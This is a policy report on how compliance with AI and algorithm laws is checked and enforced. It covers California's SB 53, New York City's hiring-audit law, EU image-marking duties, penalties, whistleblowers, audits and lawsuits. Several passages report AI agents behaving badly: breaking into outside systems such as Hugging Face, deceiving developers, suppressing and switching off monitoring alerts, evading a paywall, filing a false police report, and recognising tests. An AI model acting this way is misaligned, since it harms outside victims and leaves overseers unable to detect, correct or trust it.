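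A total of zero reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no serious incidents happened, that some happened but fell below the threshold, or that a company failed to report one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

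### Should developers report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew. The American government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

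AI developers are in a position similar to that of the airlines in 1974. OpenAI saw irregular activity in May, and Anthropic and Meta had breakouts of their own. If each company had known about the others' problems, it might have checked its test environments sooner. Nobody can prove that this would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but an agency that received all these reports could at least have seen a pattern.

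Several of those involved in the law now want a lower reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways of extending the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

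The main risk of a lower threshold is that the agency would receive too many trivial reports. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and work around some restriction in one of every 10,000. That is 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year, from a single developer. Most might be as minor as an agent using a web page it had been told to ignore. An official who had to read them all could easily overlook a serious one.

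When a reporting threshold is vague and the fines are large, cautious companies report too much, as European data protection law shows. Since May 2018 companies have had to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. In September 2018 Britain's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said his office was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and that roughly a third came from organisations whose breach did not need reporting.

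NASA's experience with aviation reports suggests that an agency can handle large numbers of reports if it plans for them. NASA receives around 100,000 a year, and its analysts screen them and study only some in depth. But NASA has had decades to build up its staff and methods, whereas California's emergency office started in January 2026. Ziosi and her co-authors say California still has to decide how to triage incident information, and they want the state to make sure it receives enough of it.

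Pilots also have a good reason to report their own mistakes. NASA can't punish them and removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. By contrast, California's emergency office can pass an AI developer's report to other state agencies, and the attorney general may then sue. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A developer that expected a lawsuit would have reason to describe its near misses vaguely.

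The risk of too many reports is a stronger objection to a broad rule than to a narrow one. California could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the hijacked German website, whether or not anyone was hurt. Only a few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP, so there would probably be dozens of such reports at most. Deception that stays inside a company is more common and harder to define. Developers could summarise it every three months, grouped by cause, so that 700 agents in one attack would appear as one entry. They must already send the state a summary of internal risk on that schedule.

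### The four tests for incident reporting

As of late 2026, developers would clearly have to report a disaster, such as an incident that killed 60 people, but it is unclear whether they must report the kinds of events they have actually disclosed. A developer and a regulator could read the deception clause differently in good faith, and it is unclear how the EU's rules apply to models that a company hasn't released.

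Filling in the report form is easy, and other industries have long met similar deadlines. Methods for detecting incidents are less well established, particularly when AI agents tamper with the records that investigators would use.

Developers have incentives both to report incidents and to stay silent. A confidential report is less embarrassing than a public one, and a company gains little by staying silent about an attack that the victim already knows about. But the developer is the first to decide whether an event must be reported, and it can save itself trouble by deciding that it doesn't. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue.

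Outsiders can discover an incident that has an outside victim, as Hugging Face and Reuters did. They can't tell whether the developer reported it to the state, because the reports are secret. If a model deceives its developer and the effects never leave the company, outsiders will probably learn of it only if the company or an employee discloses it.

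## What do outside counts of compliance show?

Outsiders can count compliance only when a law requires something they can see, such as a posted document or a marked product. They can't count incident reports, which are secret. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City requires of employers with automated hiring tools, and found them at 18. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 AI image generators for the machine-readable marks that the EU's AI Act calls for, and found them in 19. Neither count gives a rate of lawbreaking, because many of the employers may not have been covered by New York's law and the EU's duty wasn't yet in force.

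### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores job applications. The employer must:

- have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and race every year
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
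- tell candidates that it uses the tool

The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Much hiring software falls outside the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rent the same software. One bases 60% of its decision on the software's score, and the other bases 30% on the score and 70% on an interview. Only the first has to commission an audit, and nobody outside the companies can see the percentages.

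### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

An auditor starts with each group's selection rate, the share of its members who reach the next stage of hiring. The impact ratio compares this with the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate

If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%. The impact ratio for women is:

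0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67

A ratio of 1 means both groups advanced at the same rate. American regulators use a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in this example would have had to advance at least 240 women to reach 0.8. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio if the tool measures something the job needs, and a higher ratio doesn't guarantee the employer will win a lawsuit.

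Some tools produce scores instead of decisions. The auditor then uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

The ratios are easy to calculate, but the data can be hard to get. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's data. Ratios for small groups are also erratic. If the tool advances 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 1. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, this exception removed about 20% of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

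Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

### What the students found

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. They chose 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. The researchers checked everything the students found, then wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They found two more audits this way.

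| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The documents were also hard to find, even for trained searchers. Some employers put them in the website's footer and others in the FAQ. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were actually audits.

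The sample may not represent all employers, because those that hire Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, and companies that hire warehouse or shop workers might use different tools. The students searched only about four months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. They didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants, as the law allows.

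### Null compliance

Of the employers, 4.6% had posted an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool, so those without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. If all 267 did, about 5% of them had posted the required audit. If 100 did, the figure would be 14%, and if only the 14 that posted an audit did, it would be 100%.

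Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows, not what the employer has done. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and these have different legal consequences:

| What the employer may have done | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|
| Used no automated tool | No |
| Used a tool without knowing about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
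| Decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| Used a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| Had an audit done but decided not to post it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| Sent the notice by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
| Posted the documents where they are hard to find | Perhaps, since the summary must be posted "clearly and conspicuously" |

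Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. If the same were true of the other employers, the low number of audits would mostly reflect the law's narrow scope. But fewer than one in ten employers answered, and a company that knew it was breaking the law had good reason not to answer. Another employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That was a lawful way to avoid the duty, and the law's supporters might welcome it.

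Some employers may also have done more than they had to. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. So the number of audits doesn't even show how many employers thought they were required to do one.

### Why the published results look so good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues doubt this means that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair. In a related study by some of the same researchers, staff at audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to post the audit. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began their search, and didn't reply when the researchers asked why.

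An employer whose audit finds a bad result has a reason not to publish it. The city's fines could reach $547,500 a year for one violation that continued every day, while a published audit could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues say such a case could cost far more than the fines, though the settlement they cite, paid by the tutoring company iTutorGroup, was only $365,000. The difference in risk probably matters more than the difference in cost, because an employer that posts nothing may never be fined, while one that posts a ratio of 0.6 has given evidence to anyone who might bring a case against it.

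Since then, federal action has become less likely and the risk under state law clearer. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. In December 2025, New York State wrote such claims into its law, although its courts had already accepted them.

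### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a report criticising how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The DCWP had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

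The 17 potential problems don't give a rate of lawbreaking either, because one company could account for several of them and nobody has confirmed that they were violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department chose the 32 companies because they were known to have posted audits, taking them from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore doesn't cover companies that had posted none, which are the main puzzle in the students' results. But it shows that a posted audit may still fall short of the law, so the 18 employers in the students' count may not all have complied.

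The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but this worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain, because if an employer illegally fails to notify them, they don't know that software has scored them.

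The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that loses most of its complaints and rarely looks for violations itself will have little evidence either way. The second is more convincing, because the department testified publicly that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the job. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department hadn't consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

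Null compliance therefore results partly from how the city chose to enforce the law. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask each employer that posted nothing which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them.

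### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits. It promised to send complaints to the right place, check whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals leave the largest gap open, because handling complaints better won't help the department find violations that nobody reports.

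The department has since grown and become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city plans to add 71 posts to a staff of about 450. In September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases. That month it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay, not hiring software.

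The changes are less definite for hiring tools. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) says the department and two other city agencies announced on 1 October that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers only that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

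### Marks and labels on AI-generated images

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties that help people recognise AI-generated images. The provider of an image generator must mark every image the generator produces in a form that software can detect. A "deployer", which uses an AI system under its own authority, must disclose that a deep fake is artificial. The act defines a deep fake as content made or altered by AI that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Breaching either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

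As adopted in 2024, the act set August 2026 as the start date for both duties, though the EU changed several of the act's dates in July 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues did their tests well before August 2026, so an unmarked image didn't break the law at the time. They were measuring how much companies still had to do.

The researchers chose 50 popular systems from Google searches, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They asked each for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one a deep fake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. When a system refused to draw Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They checked each picture for a visible label and ran software to find two main kinds of hidden mark. Metadata is text stored in the image file alongside the picture, and an invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture itself. They also read each system's documentation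 and, where possible, its code.

| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps using another company's model through a paid connection | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that don't say whose model they use | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The 38% figure includes some weak forms of marking. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. The act requires marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, but twelve systems used metadata, which anyone can delete and social media sites often remove automatically. Nine systems had visible labels, but five of these let users remove them by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Only four of the 50 systems (8%) had a label that users couldn't simply switch off.

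In other respects the count may be too low. Some companies use watermarks that only they can detect, and Rijsbosch and colleagues could have missed these if the documentation didn't mention them. They also counted a visible label only if it was part of the image. The act doesn't say where a disclosure has to appear, so a company could argue that a caption is enough. A company that runs an app could also argue that the deployer is the customer who makes and publishes the deep fake.

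### Why companies missed these duties

Rijsbosch and colleagues think the large companies marked their images partly out of self-interest. Many of them also run social networks or search engines, and they don't want unmarked AI images to fill their sites or end up in the training data for their next model. Companies have less incentive to add visible labels, because customers want images without them. Some small companies add a label and then charge customers to remove it.

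Smaller apps also depend on the companies that supply their models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs offer watermarking software with some of their models, but the watermark was missing from many apps built on those models. An app developer can add its own mark, but it must know and care about the duty. Only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face came from providers listed in an EU country. New York's employers similarly depend on vendors, because the law makes employers responsible for auditing software that someone else built.

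The four tests show where the duties differ:

| | Bias audits in New York | Machine-readable marks | Visible labels for deep fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger clear? | No, it depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool | Mostly, though it can be unclear who the provider is on Hugging Face | No, someone has to decide whether an image is a deep fake |
| Is there an accepted method? | Yes, if the vendor shares its data | Yes, though robust marks are less common | Yes for adding a label, but picking out only the deep fakes is harder |
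| How strong is the incentive to avoid it? | Strong if the result is bad | Weak for large platforms, stronger for small apps | Strong, because labels put customers off |
| Can outsiders check it? | They can check a posted audit but can't interpret a missing one | Yes, if a detector is available | Yes, by looking at the image |

The last row shows why the image study produced clearer results than the hiring study. Anyone can ask an image generator for a picture and check whether it has a label. The picture is the evidence, so a company can't explain a missing label by saying it made no pictures. Using a hiring tool leaves no such evidence on an employer's website.

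New York could make its law more like the EU's in this respect. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that gives applicants a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and putting all the audits in one public register. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by describing their decisions differently, but outsiders would still need to find out which employers used such a system.

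### How far the lessons apply to AI developers

A count of frontier developers would cover perhaps a dozen companies instead of hundreds. A percentage would mean little because one company could change it by eight percentage points, but researchers can examine each company separately, as they did for the transparency index. A company with a large legal department is also unlikely to be missing a document because it didn't know the document was required.

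Null compliance is a smaller problem when the question is whether a law covers a company. If a little-known company released a strong model without publishing a safety framework, outsiders might not know whether it had passed the compute and revenue thresholds. They would have less doubt about OpenAI or Google. A regulator could ask a company how much compute it used, whereas a New York employer's duty depends on how its managers weigh a score.

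But a similar problem exists even when everyone knows a company is covered. Risk tiers are missing from OpenAI's system cards, and the number of incident reports is unknown. Like the gaps in New York, these concern what a company did internally, so having fewer companies to watch doesn't close them.

AI developers probably publish selectively too, but to a lesser degree than employers. An employer with a bad audit can post nothing and go unnoticed, but reporters and rival companies would quickly notice if a leading developer released a model with no safety report. The developer could more easily leave out an awkward test or choose a less demanding one, which a count of published reports would not show.

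The most useful warning comes from the Comptroller's review, which found at least 17 problems in the same companies' documents where New York's consumer agency had found one. A regulator that only confirms that a developer has posted a framework and a transparency report could also report a reassuringly low number of problems. But it has only a few developers to cover, so it can have experts read every document closely. That would be much harder for the consumer agency, which is responsible for thousands of employers and many other laws.

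## Can regulators check compliance and punish its absence?

Regulators can punish violations they can prove, but companies hold most of the evidence. The EU can impose large fines and examine models. California's SB 53 sets small fines and gives no state agency the right to inspect a model, so the state has relied on subpoenas and on what companies choose to disclose.

### When breaking the rules would save money

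Economists have a simple model of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A company that cares only about money complies when:

cost of complying < chance of punishment × penalty

For a violation to be punished, someone has to notice it and an authority then has to prove it. If there is a 50% chance that someone notices and a 20% chance that the authority then proves it, the chance of punishment is 10%.

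Suppose Northgate, the invented developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue, has promised in its safety framework to finish certain tests before each release. Finishing them would delay a new model by two weeks and cost $4 million. With a 10% chance of punishment and SB 53's maximum penalty, the expected penalty for skipping them is:

0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

Northgate would save money by breaking its promise. Better monitoring alone wouldn't change that, because even if punishment were certain, the $1 million penalty would be less than the $4 million cost of the tests. A fine of 3% of revenue, the EU's maximum, would be $60 million. At a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $6 million, and Northgate would run the tests. It would still run them at any chance above 6.7% (4 ÷ 60).

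Real maximums differ even more for a larger company:

| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |

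A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. California could seek several penalties at once, but it would need 600 violations at the maximum penalty to match the EU's figure. It is also unclear how a court would count violations. If Northgate skipped 12 tests before one release, a court might count one violation or 12.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the case,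 the penalties would total only $400,000.

The court could find far more violations than that, for example by counting each misleading statement separately. But the court orders Bonta wants could matter more than the penalties. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, which may help explain why he chose a different law.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bad publicity can cost a company more than a fine. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors would probably notice a ruling that a developer had lied about safety. But a violation that nobody discovers leads to neither a fine nor bad publicity.

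Developers also have a reason to comply because they will have to deal with the same officials again. Salvador thought this would keep most companies honest under a licensing system, where each new model needs approval. It should matter somewhat in the EU, where providers of large models repeatedly report to the AI Office. California has less influence of this kind because SB 53 doesn't require developers to get the state's approval for anything.

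A developer can't weigh the penalty for a violation it doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, says it learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face told it. Larger fines might persuade developers to spend more on monitoring. But where a duty starts only when the developer discovers a problem, they could also discourage developers from looking for one.

The model also assumes that a penalty can be as large as the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, discussed below, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. No company could pay a fine that large, so regulators have to punish earlier and smaller failures, such as skipped tests, which are harder to detect.

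### Ways to find a violation

| Method | What it can see | Who pays | What could compromise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU information requests and evaluations | Company records, the model's behaviour and possibly its code | The EU | Too few specialists, or a model that recognises the test |
| California's subpoenas | Records that the company hands over | The state | Delays, redactions and missing records |
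| Whistleblowers | Decisions and events that no public document mentions | Mostly the whistleblower, who risks a career | Fear of retaliation |
| Voluntary compliance reviews | Whatever the company agrees to show | The developer | The company chooses the reviewer and the scope |
| Illinois' audits, from 2028 | Whether the developer followed its framework | The developer | The auditor's need for repeat business |
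| California's verification organisations and registered auditors | Safety risks, or compliance with state law | The developer, if it hires one | The same, though the state sets standards for them |

### Official demands for information

The European Commission has had full powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider for refusing access or supplying false information, even if the model meets the rules.

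With these powers, the AI Office can ask OpenAI whether it has assessed a risk that a system card doesn't mention. But the office may not know which records to ask for.

No fine against a provider of a general-purpose model had become public by December 2026, but the AI Office may still have acted. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the office can request information without announcing it.

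California's subpoenas show that a demand for information can bring out incidents a company hasn't made public, but also that the company can limit what it hands over. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from its dealings with the attorney general's office. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state still alleges that OpenAI withheld details of what the complaint calls "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

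A company may also have no reliable records to hand over under subpoena if agents prevented monitoring alerts from being generated. The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a regulator wouldn't know to ask for, as the Volkswagen employee did. A member of Northgate's safety team would know if the company had skipped a test or executives had ignored a bad result, which an outsider reading the framework and the system card might miss.

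SB 53 bans large developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, their reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, so a journalist can't use such a request to identify them.

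But the special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Assembly's (2025) analysis of the July 2025 draft described protection for contractors as well, but by September the legislature's analysts mentioned only employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualified.

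The gap matters because the person who finds a problem may not work on safety. At Northgate, it might be an engineer who maintains the data centre and notices that an agent has deleted logs, or a contractor hired for three months to test a model. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the engineer's position, since California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. That law helps less when the danger is real but the conduct may be lawful. For example, in the state's view, OpenAI did not break SB 53 when it didn't report the Hugging Face attack.

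Legal protection may also not be enough to get employees to speak up. Bonta accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. A researcher with valuable company shares could have a strong retaliation case and still not want to spend years in court. If all potential whistleblowers reason this way, the regulator will hear from none of them, even those the law protects.

### Compliance reviews and audits

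*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a more regular method, in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework.

Checking compliance differs from testing a model. An evaluator might test whether Northgate's model can help someone make a biological weapon, while a compliance reviewer would check whether Northgate ran the biological tests on the promised date, gave the results to the right executives and applied the safeguards it had described. The reviewer would need access to internal records and staff but wouldn't have to solve the problem of evaluation awareness.

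Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks they identify include the cost, possible damage to the company's reputation from a bad report, and the security risk of giving outsiders confidential information. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems, and they describe options ranging from minimal to comprehensive reviews. A minimal review would be cheaper, but a company could pass it without showing the reviewer much.

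Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, but the developers will still choose and pay their auditors. An auditor with four clients who pay the same amount would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a harsh report. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

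California passed two laws in September 2026 meant to make outside reviewers more trustworthy. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which assess models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported the signing on 11 September, and Newsom told agencies later that month to speed up the work.

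These laws regulate the reviewers but don't require frontier developers to undergo continuous review. Two months later, Newsom's advisers recommended adding that requirement.

### Staff and money

Official figures on staff and budgets are scarce. The European Commission has put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but fewer can examine a frontier model, because the total includes people who work on research, policy and support for businesses. A regulator that lacks specialists may find few violations, as New York City's consumer agency showed.

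California is competing with companies to hire from a small group of experts. After working on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, one writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group joined OpenAI. Regulators may often have to negotiate with former colleagues, though these moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased.

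Wiblin supports stricter regulation in the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, but concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading company in depth. He also wants the state to fund its agencies before new duties begin, because hiring takes time. Otherwise an office could have the power to demand evidence before it has staff who can understand it.

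### The lawsuit against five developers

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but on 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, filed in San Francisco Superior Court. Four days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a separate case under the same law against OpenAI alone.

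The nonprofits mainly argue that developing the most advanced AI is itself an unlawful business practice, not that the companies missed a filing or broke a safety framework. A company could therefore lose the case even if it had complied with every duty in SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits object to include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and developing artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups call the companies' conduct a public nuisance and want a court to bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

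Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The groups cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who has warned of "civilization destruction". They also list incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia.

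As private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling may help them, because it allows an organisation to meet this test if it spent resources countering a practice that threatened its mission. They must then persuade a judge that a forecast of disaster, together with incidents that have so far done limited damage, justifies stopping an industry. The companies could also point out that the legislature considered these risks when it passed SB 53 and chose to require transparency instead of a ban.

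Using leaders' warnings about risk as evidence could also leave the public less informed. If the warnings help plaintiffs to win, companies' lawyers will advise executives to say less, and the documents that SB 53 requires will become less informative.

As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. Other governments are asking courts for similar but narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models follow human values.

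### California's recommendations of 18 November 2026

Six days after the nonprofits sued, Governor Newsom released a report on how to strengthen SB 53. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The main proposals would change the law as follows:

| | SB 53 now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
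| Independent checks | None required | Licensed evaluators check companies during training, development and use |
| Incident reports | Narrow definition; 15 days | Any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt; 48 hours for most reports |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for employees who work on serious risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power to order one | The state can order one immediately |
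| AI that does AI research | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Quarterly reports on computing power, which the state can cap |

The evaluators would give the state their findings without redactions. California would license them and could revoke the licence of any evaluator that lost its independence. The report also suggests that officials might assign evaluators to companies. This would protect evaluators' independence better than a code of conduct, since a developer couldn't replace an evaluator that had criticised it.

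According to Wiblin, the recommendations would require a developer to prove that it complied, and a court could make that proof a condition of developing further models. A missing record would then count against the developer, whereas now it may protect the developer because the attorney general has to prove a violation.

The penalties would also be much larger in practice. If a model brings in half of a company's $20 billion in yearly revenue, an order to shut down the model would cost the company about $27 million a day in revenue, compared with a single fine of up to $1 million under SB 53.

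UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how an emergency shutdown order would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, end the order once the danger passed, and investigate what happened. Companies would also have to test their own shutdown plans, including against a model that resisted shutdown.

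None of this is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January. Wiblin notes that Becerra's statement of support covered standards, independent checks, incident reporting and shutdowns but not the cap on AI-run research. A bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

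### Cost, competition and federal pre-emption

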